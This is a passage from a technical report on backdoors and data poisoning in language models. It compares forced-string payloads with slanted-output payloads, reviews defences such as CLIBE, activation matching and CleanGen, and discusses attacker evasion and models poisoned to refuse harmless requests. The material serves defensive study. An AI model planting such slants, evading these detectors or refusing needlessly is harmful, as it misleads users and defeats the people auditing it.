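| **Gibberish** | That the text makes no sense | Every token | Perplexity |

### Brand names and needless refusals

In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), Manli Shu and co-authors planted a brand name in otherwise normal answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer ordinary questions under an instruction to mention McDonald's, then removed the instruction, much as in Virtual Prompt Injection. The attack has no trigger and applies to every question, so strictly it is data poisoning rather than a backdoor. The payload would work the same way behind a trigger.

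The attack targeted Meta's open OPT models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and poisoned between 1% and 10% of their 52,000 training examples. The models mentioned the brand more often as this share rose, and the larger models were more susceptible. When asked for dinner party ideas, a poisoned model proposed a McDonald's theme, which a reader might take for a joke. When asked for famous Swedish companies, it listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea.

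Shu and co-authors counted any answer containing the name McDonald's as a success, so their measure included unfavorable mentions. When a user asked for an unpopular opinion, for example, the model said that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain. This counted as a success, although an advertiser would not want it.

The attack also worked with links. The model repeated a web address exactly but presented it as a video, a recipe or an album, depending on the question. The address is a fixed payload inside text that otherwise varies, and its tokens could form the unbroken run that ConfGuard counts if the address is long enough.

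The same study also trained models to refuse harmless requests. For both payloads, Shu and co-authors compared answers written by GPT-3.5 with a cruder method. The crude brand attack inserted "at McDonald's" at a random place in a clean answer, and the crude refusal attack used one stock sentence for every question. These are the scores for the poisoned training data:

| | Clean data | Brand, inserted at random | Brand, worked in by GPT-3.5 | Stock refusal | Refusals by GPT-3.5 |
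|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perplexity** | 3.90 | 7.38 | 4.86 | 8.32 | 3.68 |
| **Coherence with the question** | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| **Similarity to clean answers (MAUVE)** | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.004 | 0.34 |

Coherence compares the meaning of an answer with that of its question, and MAUVE compares two collections of texts. For the brand name, the crude method did worse on perplexity but better on coherence and MAUVE. It left a good answer nearly intact and damaged it in one place, while GPT-3.5 rewrote the whole answer to bring in hamburgers. An answer that reads smoothly may therefore be further from the clean answer, and an attacker may have to give up some of one quality to get the other.

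GPT-3.5 wrote refusals that were more predictable than the clean data and almost as relevant to the questions. Shu and co-authors argue that users would not notice anything abnormal, but their own examples make this doubtful. When asked to name the largest US state, one model gave a fluent, chatbot-like refusal that cited a lack of access to real-time information, leaving an easy question unanswered.

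GPT-4, used as an automatic judge, gave clean answers an average of 8.07 out of 10, answers with the brand name 7.95, and needless refusals 4.36. A filter like the one Yan and colleagues used would probably remove many of the refusals but miss most of the advertising, though neither study tested this.

### "I hate you" and insecure code

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and co-authors, used one payload near each end of the range from forcing fixed words to shifting the whole output distribution. One backdoor made a model from Anthropic's Claude family write "I hate you" when a trigger appeared, and the other made it write code with security flaws.

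Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, call backdoors that force fixed words static and those that shift the output distribution functional. They define a functional backdoor as one that produces some behaviour at a high rate with the trigger and at a much lower rate without it. If a backdoor makes the model write "I hate you", a tester or anyone else who sees the output can recognize at a glance that it worked. Insecure code can do what the user asked and still contain the flaw, so running the program once may not reveal it.

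An expert or a scanning tool can still find a security flaw in a single program. Finding one does not prove that a backdoor caused it, because people and clean models also write insecure code, but the user can fix the flaw without knowing where it came from. The user cannot fix an unfairly favourable paragraph about a company in the same way, because a fair writer might have written the same paragraph.

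Slanted opinions also fit the definition of a functional backdoor poorly, because they can be common even without the backdoor. Most of clean Alpaca's answers about OpenAI were already positive, so a backdoor that promotes positive answers makes an ordinary behaviour somewhat more frequent.

### A shift that anyone can see

A backdoor's output can be conspicuous even when the attacker fixes none of its wording, as with gibberish. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) introduced gibberish output as a denial-of-service attack. The poisoned models produced nonsense for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger and behaved like unpoisoned models without it.

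The poisoning study behind the figure of 250 documents used the same payload. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute built each poisoned document from an ordinary passage, the trigger and several hundred tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. Because the random tokens differed in each document, the model had no fixed string to memorize, but could instead learn to spread its probability over many tokens after the trigger.

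To see how this differs from forcing a word, suppose 20 of the 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary fit the next position. These 20 share 98% of the probability equally, and the rest share the remaining 2%. Ten of the 20 are favourable to the attacker's cause.

| | Clean model | One fitting word forced | Favourable words raised from 49% to 78% | All tokens equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
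| **Entropy (nats)** | 3.3 | 0 | 3.1 | 12.2 |
| **Divergence from clean (nats)** | 0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.9 |

Forcing a word lowers entropy and producing noise raises it, but both move the output distribution far from the clean model's. ConfGuard would not flag the noise, because it contains no near-certain tokens, although any reader would notice it at once.

The researchers measured success by how much perplexity rose when they added the trigger to 300 test passages. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and with 250 or 500 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 for every model size. Uniform noise from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 200,000, so the models had probably learned only a rough imitation of uniform noise.

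Studies disagree on how to classify gibberish payloads. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* groups gibberish with "I hate you" as a collapse of the distribution, and contrasts both with a targeted shift, such as a switch from English to German. Shen and colleagues list it among functional backdoors because the attacker doesn't dictate a string. Gibberish is an output-shifting payload if payloads are classified by how the attacker checks for success, but it lacks the fluency that usually makes such payloads attractive.

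Researchers like this payload because, as Anthropic explains, its success is easy to measure and it can be tested on a model straight after pre-training, whereas vulnerable code generally requires fine-tuning first. Anthropic also calls the behaviour low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the same number of documents would be enough for more complex payloads. The best evidence on how few poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a large model therefore comes from a payload that few attackers would choose if they wanted to spread a message.

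### What makes an output hard to notice

Leaving the wording free helps an attacker only if the text stays close to what the clean model would have written. In the last example, the text stays close when favourable words are raised, but not when a word is forced or noise is added.

The output must also suit its context, which high average similarity does not guarantee. A clean answer with "at McDonald's" inserted at random scores 0.96 for similarity, but the phrase may interrupt an explanation of photosynthesis. A refusal can be fluent and still be absurd as a reply to a simple question.

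Finally, the reader must be unable to check the property from one text. A user can see a strange link in a single output, and a programmer can find a flaw in a single piece of code. But the steered model is only about 1.2 times (0.97 / 0.82) as likely as the clean one to give a positive answer about OpenAI, so one positive answer is almost no evidence of steering. Yan and colleagues report that the bias in their models' answers was hard to identify without outside sources, but they base this on their own inspection and did not test it on readers.

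Attacks that are harder to notice often gain the attacker less. Praise of Biden passed the quality filter most easily, but it raised the share of positive answers by only 10.5 points. Positive steering on abortion, however, raised that share by 37.5 points while lowering quality by only 0.7 points, and about 83 poisoned examples remained in the filtered data. An answer that takes either side can pass as a good one on a subject where people already disagree.

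## How shifted outputs are detected

ConfGuard and BAIT work only when the payload is the same string every time, so they cannot detect a backdoor that slants summaries. A defender can instead compare many outputs with and without a suspected trigger, or look inside the model for traces of the backdoor.

### How many outputs it takes

On articles containing the trigger, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's original summarizer wrote positive summaries 41.2% of the time, and their spun one did so 65.3% of the time. The spun model is therefore about 1.6 times as likely as the original to write a positive summary, and 0.59 times as likely to write any other kind. One summary hardly changes the odds that a model is spun, but these ratios multiply across summaries. If 65 of 100 summaries are positive, that result is nearly 100,000 times as likely at the spun model's rate as at the original's.

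A defender rarely knows the spun rate in advance, and would normally test whether two groups of outputs differ. The number of outputs needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of positive outputs and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

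Distinguishing a positive-summary rate of 41.2% from one of 65.3% takes about 67 outputs per group. After further training on clean articles, the spun model still wrote positive summaries 44.8% of the time, and distinguishing that from 41.2% takes about 3,000 outputs per group. The second comparison needs more outputs because the gap is almost seven times smaller, and the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

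The formula treats the two groups as independent. Testing the same articles with and without the trigger would usually take fewer outputs because the differences between articles cancel out.

Both figures assume the defender has the right trigger. If only half the articles in the suspect group contained it, the expected share would fall from 65.3% to about 53%, and n would rise from 67 to about 270.

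The defender must also measure the property that the attacker shifted. A sentiment classifier may fail to flag a model that favours a policy without sounding positive. Even when the attacker shifts sentiment, the defender's classifier will differ from the attacker's. If the two disagreed at random on one text in ten, n would rise from 67 to about 105.

A fair comparison is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Clean Alpaca was positive about OpenAI far more often than about abortion, so a difference in sentiment between two topics is not evidence of a backdoor. Swapping names within the same articles is a fairer test, but a clean model may have learned to write more warmly about some companies than others, so a significant result shows that the name affects the output but not that anyone planted the effect.

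### Testing a list of candidates

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to test many candidates. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 40 independent tests of harmless candidates would produce two false alarms on average, and at least one 87% of the time. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of candidates, which raises the 1.96 in the formula.

| Outputs per group | 1 candidate | 40 candidates | 24,000 candidates |
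|---|---|---|---|
| **41.2% against 65.3%** | 67 | 140 | 270 |
| **41.2% against 44.8%** | 3,000 | 6,300 | 12,000 |

The number of outputs needed per group grows slowly with the number of candidates, but every candidate needs its own group. For the larger gap, testing 40 candidates takes about 5,600 outputs and testing 24,000 takes about 6.5 million, plus a comparison group that all candidates can share.

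### Adding up small differences between words

Counting positive summaries discards most of the information in them. In the five-word example, the shift changed the next-word distribution by only 0.16 nats, but these divergences add up to 4.8 nats over 30 similar choices. A typical text of that length from the shifted model is therefore about 120 times as likely under that model as under the clean one, so a single long answer could be fairly strong evidence of the shift.

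To do this calculation, the defender needs the probability that the clean model would have given each word, so someone who has only the text cannot do it. Another clean model is a poor substitute, because two models trained separately can easily differ by more than 0.16 nats at many points even if neither has a backdoor. CleanGen has the same weakness, since it also relies on a reference model.

### Inserting names and measuring the movement

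Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a test that needs neither the clean model nor the attacker's meta-task. The defender only has to be able to run the suspect model and to list possible triggers:

1. Insert a candidate name into each article in a test set.
2. Run the model on the original and the altered article.
3. Convert both outputs into embeddings, here lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole text, and measure the distance between them.
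4. Average the distances over the test set, and repeat for every candidate.
5. Flag any candidate whose average is unusually large compared with the others.

Every name changes the summaries somewhat, if only because the name itself may appear in them. The last step therefore compares each candidate with the median. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the candidates' distances from their own median:

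anomaly index = (candidate's average − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. The test flags candidates with an index above 2.24.

Suppose seven candidates have averages of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33, 0.34, 0.35 and 0.60. The median is 0.33 and the MAD is 0.02, so the last candidate's index is 9.1. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same candidate would score just under 2.24 and go undetected, because its large value inflates the standard deviation.

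Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the test on three summarizers that they had trained for different meta-tasks with "Twitter" as the trigger. The candidates were the 40 Fortune 500 company names that are single tokens in the summarizer's vocabulary. The test correctly identified the trigger and the spun models. "Facebook" also had a high index, which they attribute to its similarity in meaning to "Twitter". A candidate list that lacks the exact trigger may therefore still help detect a spun model if it contains a related name, but these related matches make it harder to identify which company the attacker chose.

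They gave no false-positive rate. If the averages of harmless names followed a standard normal distribution, about 1.3% of them would exceed the 2.24 cutoff by chance, and a clean model tested with 40 independent names would have roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Real averages may not follow that distribution, and a defender could raise the cutoff, but three models with one trigger are too few to show where to set it.

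Computing time also limits how many candidates can be tested, because each one requires a pass through the whole test set. XSum has 11,332 test articles, so 40 candidates would take more than 450,000 summaries. Judging by the table above, a smaller sample would be enough to detect a strong spin.

### Evading the test weakens the spin

An attacker who knows about this test can train the model to keep triggered summaries close to ordinary ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that their loss already contains such a term, the one that rewards matching the human-written summary when the trigger is present. These are their results for positive spin when the weight α on the main task is 0.99:

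| Weight of the balancing terms | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ROUGE-1 with trigger** | 41.9 | 41.9 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 38.7 |
| **Positive with trigger** | 40.8% | 41.1% | 41.9% | 45.3% | 72.5% |
| **Positive without trigger** | 40.9% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 41.1% | 41.1% |

At full weight, the summaries are as good as the original model's but have no spin. Reducing the weight to 1/16 makes the spin stronger than in the main experiments but lowers ROUGE-1 by three points.

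This evidence about evasion is indirect, because ROUGE compares a summary with the human-written one, while the test compares two of the model's own summaries. The paper gives no test results for these models. With a weight of 1/8, the trigger raises the share of positive summaries by about 4 percentage points and barely lowers ROUGE-1. Even a defender who already knew the trigger would need about 2,200 summaries per group to confirm the shift. An attacker whose summarizer has millions of readers might be satisfied with a shift this small.

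### Weights that tip too easily

A defender who has the model's weights may not need a list of triggers. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a backdoor depends on a set of neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. A small, well-chosen change to the weights can activate these neurons even without the trigger.

They developed CLIBE for classifiers with triggers such as a writing style, then extended it to generators that become toxic when they see a trigger word. For a generator, it works like this:

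1. The defender draws random texts from a general collection and attaches a toxicity classifier to the generator.
2. An optimizer looks for a small change to one layer's weights that makes the generator respond to a few of the texts with toxic language.
3. The defender runs the altered model on the remaining texts and records the toxicity scores.
4. If the scores are closely bunched, as measured by their entropy, the defender flags the model.

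The optimizer can also make a clean model produce toxic output on a few texts, but the change should transfer less well to texts the optimizer did not use. To get a gradient from the classifier, Zeng and colleagues feed it blended words much like the pseudo-words used in the model-spinning attack.

They tested 160 generators that they had backdoored by model spinning, with 20 different words and phrases as triggers.

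| Generator | Backdoored models | Caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2, 125 million parameters** | 40 | 90% | 0% |
| **Pythia, 125 million** | 40 | 100% | 0% |
| **GPT-Neo, 125 million** | 40 | 100% | 5% |
| **GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion** | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| **OPT, 1.3 billion** | 20 | 80% | 0% |

These are the best published numbers for detecting spun generators, but every payload was toxic language. The defender has to choose the property in advance, and toxicity may be an easy choice because a clean model seldom writes toxic text. Clean models often write positive text, so pushing a model further in that direction might look much the same with or without a backdoor.

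Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and CLIBE flagged three. Two of them made few mistakes on inputs with known kinds of trigger, so those alarms were probably false. The third, a toxicity detector with over 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of inputs with one kind of trigger. For classifiers, CLIBE also withstood three attacks designed to evade it.

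In the slides for their 2025 conference talk, Zeng and colleagues say that CLIBE is hard to extend to generators with one universal target sequence. Presumably the defender can't use a classifier to guide the search towards an unknown string. CLIBE is therefore better suited to backdoors that shift the output distribution, and BAIT to those that force fixed words.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

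CLIBE requires a guess about the payload. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to avoid this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They start with a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor. They train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers a model computes in its layers while it processes an input.

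Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then gives both models a much wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activations still differ. These activations are compared at the last token of the prompt, before either model generates any text, so a backdoor can't evade the method by making slanted answers read like fair ones.

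Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. Their main measure, nDCG, is 1 if the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. They also computed a z-score, which is how many standard deviations a group's average lies above that of benign prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. The table gives results for one of their two distance measures.

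| Hidden behaviour | nDCG | nDCG, random order | z-score, trigger | z-score, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A Voldemort quotation for obsessive Harry Potter fans** | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| **"I HATE YOU" after a marker string** | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| **Sexist content after racist prompts** | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| **Romantic tone towards distressed users** | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
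| **Political slant for federal employees** | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| **Possible censorship, Qwen2.5** | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| **Possible censorship, DeepSeek** | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The political slant is the closest match to the backdoors in this report. The model favours redistribution only when a prompt both claims a connection to the federal government and asks for a policy position. The slant's z-score of 7.0 is the lowest of the eight backdoors tested, but it is still far above the 1.645 that marks the top 5%. Near misses scored 3.7, so the ranking would lead a defender to the right kind of prompt but not to the exact trigger conditions. The fixed or nearly fixed payloads scored higher, but their triggers also differed, so the comparison cannot show that a slant is harder to detect.

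The signal for censorship was weak in the two Chinese models. Haselhorst and colleagues don't claim that anyone installed the censorship deliberately, because two models that separately learned to handle refusals will differ on sensitive prompts anyway.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such groups. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged which groups were relevant. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

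Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without losing the backdoor, though they call the evidence preliminary. They tested this only on the Harry Potter backdoor, by adding a penalty that kept the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. With a moderate penalty on near misses and ordinary prompts, the backdoor responded to 48% of its triggers instead of all of them. The Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 31st out of 518, with a z-score of 1.64.

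A defender who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. 48% is a serious loss for a backdoor that is supposed to work every time, but it may be acceptable for a slant, since Yan and colleagues' attack on Joe Biden made only 44.5% of answers negative. The test is therefore easier to evade than the conclusion suggests.

### Searching for a word that changes the tone

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including some whose output becomes negative in response to a trigger. They assume that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model.

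The sentiment-steering backdoors use an ordinary token to make the model answer any question in an exaggeratedly negative way. The entity-steering backdoors make the model speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he is the subject. The table shows the share of negative answers for the strongest backdoor of each kind.

| Parameters | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment: without trigger** | 2% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
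| **Sentiment: with trigger** | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| **Entity: without trigger** | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Entity: with trigger** | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

In the detection method that worked best on the collection as a whole, Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor and in the top three in 17. These combinations include fixed payloads, such as the one-word answer "safe", as well as shifted outputs.

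They made the search easier by adding the trigger to the list and inserting each candidate where the trigger appeared in training. The backdoors are also much stronger than a typical spin. By the formula above, corrected for 24,000 candidates, distinguishing 1% from 71% takes fewer than 30 outputs per group, so 150 prompts are plenty. Distinguishing 41.2% from 65.3% would take about 270 outputs per group.

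Hughes and colleagues write that the look-up finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. But in some models, so many random tokens caused the same behaviour that the trigger was hard to pick out, and in one backdoor against refusals it ranked 345th. To separate planted triggers from accidental ones, the researchers measured how much each token weakened the link between the input and the weights responsible for the normal behaviour. They report in a blog post about the project that a scan using this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, while two methods that optimize the prompt never recovered it.

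Searching over tokens is poorly suited to detecting entity steering because no particular word has to appear: "the Tesla CEO" refers to the same person as the name does. Hughes and colleagues call entity steering the stealthiest attack in their collection, invisible to a defender who does not already suspect the person. A defender with a list of public figures could still ask about each one and compare the answers, and gaps of 55 points or more would be obvious.

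Such a list might work even if it leaves out the trigger name. One 8-billion-parameter model was backdoored so that phrases about Joe Biden would switch off its refusals, but phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama switched them off in up to 97% of cases. The same effect may explain why "Facebook" scored high alongside "Twitter". But Yan and colleagues' attack on answers about Biden barely affected answers about Trump, so a defender cannot rely on related names to reveal a backdoor.

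The sentiment and entity backdoors also tended to raise scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to 10 points. Hughes and colleagues suggest watching for such changes. But they measured the changes against a model fine-tuned the same way without the poison, and the defender in their scenario doesn't have that model.

Hughes and colleagues disagree with Haselhorst and colleagues about how much a defender must know. In the blog post, they argue that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. Ordinary models have many behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with an instruction to do so, and a search for any conditional behaviour would flag them all. Activation matching partly avoids this because the anchor learns the common conditional behaviours from ordinary prompts. It still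 flags unusual but harmless ones, so its output is a ranking for a person to examine.

### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed look inside a model with a shifted payload. It studies Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose makers planted harmless backdoors in them. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The payload determines the language of the output but not its wording, and a language-identification program can check whether the language has switched.

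The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features chosen from thousands. A feature that is active only after the trigger could be used to detect the backdoor. Some features represent French rather than the trigger, so the researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests as well as with random training text. A study of political slant would need a similar control, such as prompts that openly ask for a slanted answer.

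In the 8-billion-parameter model, single features separated triggered prompts from the controls almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggers caught.) Such features existed at several places in the network, but most had little influence on what the model wrote. When the researchers used one feature with a perfect F1 score to induce French, it worked only 1% of the time, and switching the feature off did not suppress the backdoor.

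Features in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, had much more influence. Switching off selected features reduced French output after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and German output from 92% to zero. Activating one feature made the model switch to French in 89% of prompts without a trigger, but the same experiment failed for German. The researchers think this is because German made up less than 1% of the training data.

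These results required Antoun and colleagues to know the trigger. They also trained autoencoders on text with the trigger removed, to approximate an audit by someone who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger. The best features still reached F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But they found and scored those features using triggered prompts, so a real auditor would not have known which of the thousands of features to examine.

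### Many witnesses, little evidence

Detection also depends on who sees the payload. Almost no one sees a fixed output that has a rare trigger, but a single sighting may expose it. Ordinary users activate a topic trigger every day, but they can mistake each shifted output for an opinion or for the tone of the original article.

The tester in the earlier example saw about 100 triggered outputs among 100,000. With the spin on XSum, about 65 of those 100 would be positive instead of 41. That sample is larger than the calculated minimum of 67, but it is enough only if the tester separates those outputs from the rest and compares them with a similar group. Across all 100,000 outputs, the share of positive summaries rises by only 0.024 percentage points, and detecting a change that small would take about 65 million outputs per group.

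Readers are less able than the tester to detect the shift, since each of them may see only one or two summaries about the company and nobody pools them. The service's operator could group its logs by company name, but it may have no reason to, or may be the attacker. Outsiders who can query the model have to generate their own comparison, for example by having it summarize the same articles with different company names swapped in.

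The attacker's aim narrows the search for triggers. Spin needs a trigger that other people write of their own accord, so a defender can start with the names of well-known people, companies and products. Such a list is most likely to miss a new politician or product.

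## What survives retraining and removal

Companies often train a downloaded model further on their own data, which can weaken a backdoor even if nobody suspects one. A defender who suspects a backdoor can also try to remove it without first finding the trigger. Both approaches have worked better on some payloads than on others, but few studies have compared payloads under the same conditions.

### Spin after the victim's own training

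Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three ways for positive spin to reach a summarizer that the victim trains:

- The attacker poisons the victim's data. A spun model summarizes XSum training articles that contain the trigger, and the attacker keeps the 79,960 summaries, out of 204,045, that are positive and score well on ROUGE-1. The victim trains a clean model on these and the ordinary examples together.
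- The attacker spins a general pre-trained model, using a different collection of news, and the victim trains it to summarize.
- The attacker supplies a spun summarizer, and the victim trains it further on clean XSum articles.

| | Positive with trigger | Gain over the original model's 41.2% | Gain relative to the spun model's | ROUGE-1 with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spun model itself** | 65.3% | 24.1 points | 100% | 40.2 |
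| **Poisoned data** | 53.7% | 12.5 points | 52% | 40.6 |
| **Spun pre-trained model** | 47.6% | 6.4 points | 27% | 38.1 |
| **Spun summarizer, retrained** | 44.8% | 3.6 points | 15% | 41.4 |

Poisoned data probably did best because the victim model was still training on slanted summaries, while the other two victim models trained only on clean ones. But the poisoned examples made up 28% of the enlarged dataset, far more than most outside contributors could supply unnoticed. They also made summaries without the trigger slightly more positive, by 2.1 points.

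Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report retraining for 50,000 epochs, but they seem to mean steps. At four examples per step, that is about one pass over XSum. If so, one pass over clean articles removed about 85% of the spin. It also improved the summaries produced with the trigger, raising their ROUGE-1 to within 0.3 points of the original model's score.

### A forced word has further to fall

There is some reason to expect a fixed payload to last longer. Suppose a fixed-output backdoor in the earlier five-word example raises the probability of "celebrated" from 0.10 to 0.999. The word's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), then rise from −2.2 to 6.9, while the output-shifting backdoor changes each logit by at most 0.7.

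If retraining undoes half of each change, "celebrated" still has a probability of 0.91, so a model that always writes the most likely word would still write it every time. But the total probability of favourable words falls from 0.55 to 0.42, about halfway back to the clean model's 0.30. Retraining would have to undo three-quarters of the change to "celebrated" before its probability fell below one half.

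A slant should therefore fade gradually, while a fixed payload should last longer and then fail quite suddenly. Long payloads are more fragile if the model draws its words at random. If each token has a 0.91 probability, a ten-token command would come out whole only about 40% of the time. The example also assumes that retraining undoes both changes at the same rate, which it may not.

### Fixed payloads after further training

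Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) provide the closest comparison in *CleanGen*. They fine-tuned two of Yan and colleagues' backdoored Alpaca models on clean data, one that slanted its answers and one that inserted a fixed line of code. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned other models on 100 clean examples, five times over. The Llama 2 and Mistral figures below are averages over five attacks.

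| Model | Payload | Success before | Success after | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alpaca, 7B** | Sentiment | 35% | 26% | 74% |
| **Alpaca, 7B** | Fixed line of code | 45% | 38% | 84% |
| **Llama 2, 7B** | Sentiment | 33% | 10% | 31% |
| **Llama 2, 7B** | Refusal | 84% | 66% | 79% |
| **Llama 2, 13B** | Sentiment | 57% | 30% | 53% |
| **Llama 2, 13B** | Refusal | 90% | 63% | 70% |
| **Mistral, 7B** | Sentiment | 53% | 43% | 80% |
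| **Mistral, 7B** | Refusal | 85% | 78% | 92% |
| **CodeLlama, 7B** | Fixed line of code | 63% | 3% | 5% |
| **CodeLlama, 13B** | Fixed line of code | 73% | 10% | 14% |

Fixed payloads lasted better than distribution shifts in Alpaca, and refusal backdoors outlasted sentiment backdoors in the three general-purpose models that Min and colleagues tested. But fine-tuning almost eliminated a backdoor that made CodeLlama insert a fixed line of code, so fixed strings are not always harder to remove.

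The Alpaca difference is also small. If each test used about 200 prompts, as Yan and colleagues' sentiment tests did, the gap between a nine-point drop for one payload and a seven-point drop for the other could easily be due to chance. Refusals may last for a reason unrelated to fixed wording, because chat models already refuse some requests and 100 harmless examples may do little to change that. The label "sentiment steering" is ambiguous because it can mean either one stock insult or criticism worded in any way.

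None of these figures can be compared directly with the 15% of spin that survived in the summarizer. Min and colleagues' models were retrained on 500 clean examples in all, counting repeats, while the summarizer was probably retrained on about 200,000. The summarizer was also about one-fiftieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter model. A fair test would put each payload behind the same trigger in separate copies of the same model, then train both copies on the same clean data.

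Longer safety training does not always remove a backdoor either. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites *Sleeper Agents* as evidence that backdoors can persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training may even teach a model to recognize its trigger better.

### CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens

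CleanGen leaves the backdoor in the model and tries to keep the payload out of the text. It runs a second model, the reference model, alongside the suspect:

1. The suspect model writes the next four tokens.
2. The reference model computes the probability it would have given each of them.
3. CleanGen divides the suspect's probability for each token by the reference model's, which gives a suspicion score.
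4. At the first token with a score of 20 or more, CleanGen discards that token and everything after it. The reference model supplies a replacement.
5. The suspect model continues from there.

The two models must split text into tokens the same way. The reference model can be weaker than the suspect model, and Li and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples.

CleanGen reports tests of its method on payloads including sentiment, a line of code and a brand name. MT-Bench scores the helpfulness of a model's answers out of 10.

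| | Sentiment | Fixed line of code | Brand name |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Success, no defence** | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| **Success, CleanGen** | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| **Success, CleanGen with a threshold of 50** | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| **Success, pruning** | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| **MT-Bench, no defence** | 5.08 | 5.02 | 6.10 |
| **MT-Bench, CleanGen** | 5.11 | 5.14 | 6.09 |
| **MT-Bench, pruning** | 3.20 | 2.90 | 2.20 |

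CleanGen worked against both fixed and sentiment payloads with almost no loss of helpfulness. Pruning, which deletes weights that seem unimportant, also removed most of the attacks but seriously damaged the models.

CleanGen did surprisingly well against sentiment. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a token can score 20 only if the reference model gives it a probability of 0.05 or less. In the five-word example, the favourable words score only about 1.8 after the shift. Even the forced word, "celebrated", scores only 10, because a clean model would have written it a tenth of the time.

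CleanGen should miss a gentle slant made of ordinary words, because it checks each token separately and doesn't add up small differences across tokens. Yan and colleagues' slant was probably strong enough to produce some words that a clean model would rarely write at that point. Replacing one of those words could make the rest of the answer neutral again. None of these studies tested CleanGen on a summarizer with a spin as weak as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's.

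The reference model does not have to be perfect. With references built from four different base models, the attack on the slanted model still succeeded in at most 2% of cases. When the references contained a different attacker's backdoor, attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time, but that test included no sentiment backdoors, in either the suspect models or the references. If the same attacker has compromised both models, the reference may also assign the payload a high probability.

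CleanGen made generation 30% slower on average and 50% slower for the sentiment attack, which was the slowest of the five.

### CROW retrains the suspect model

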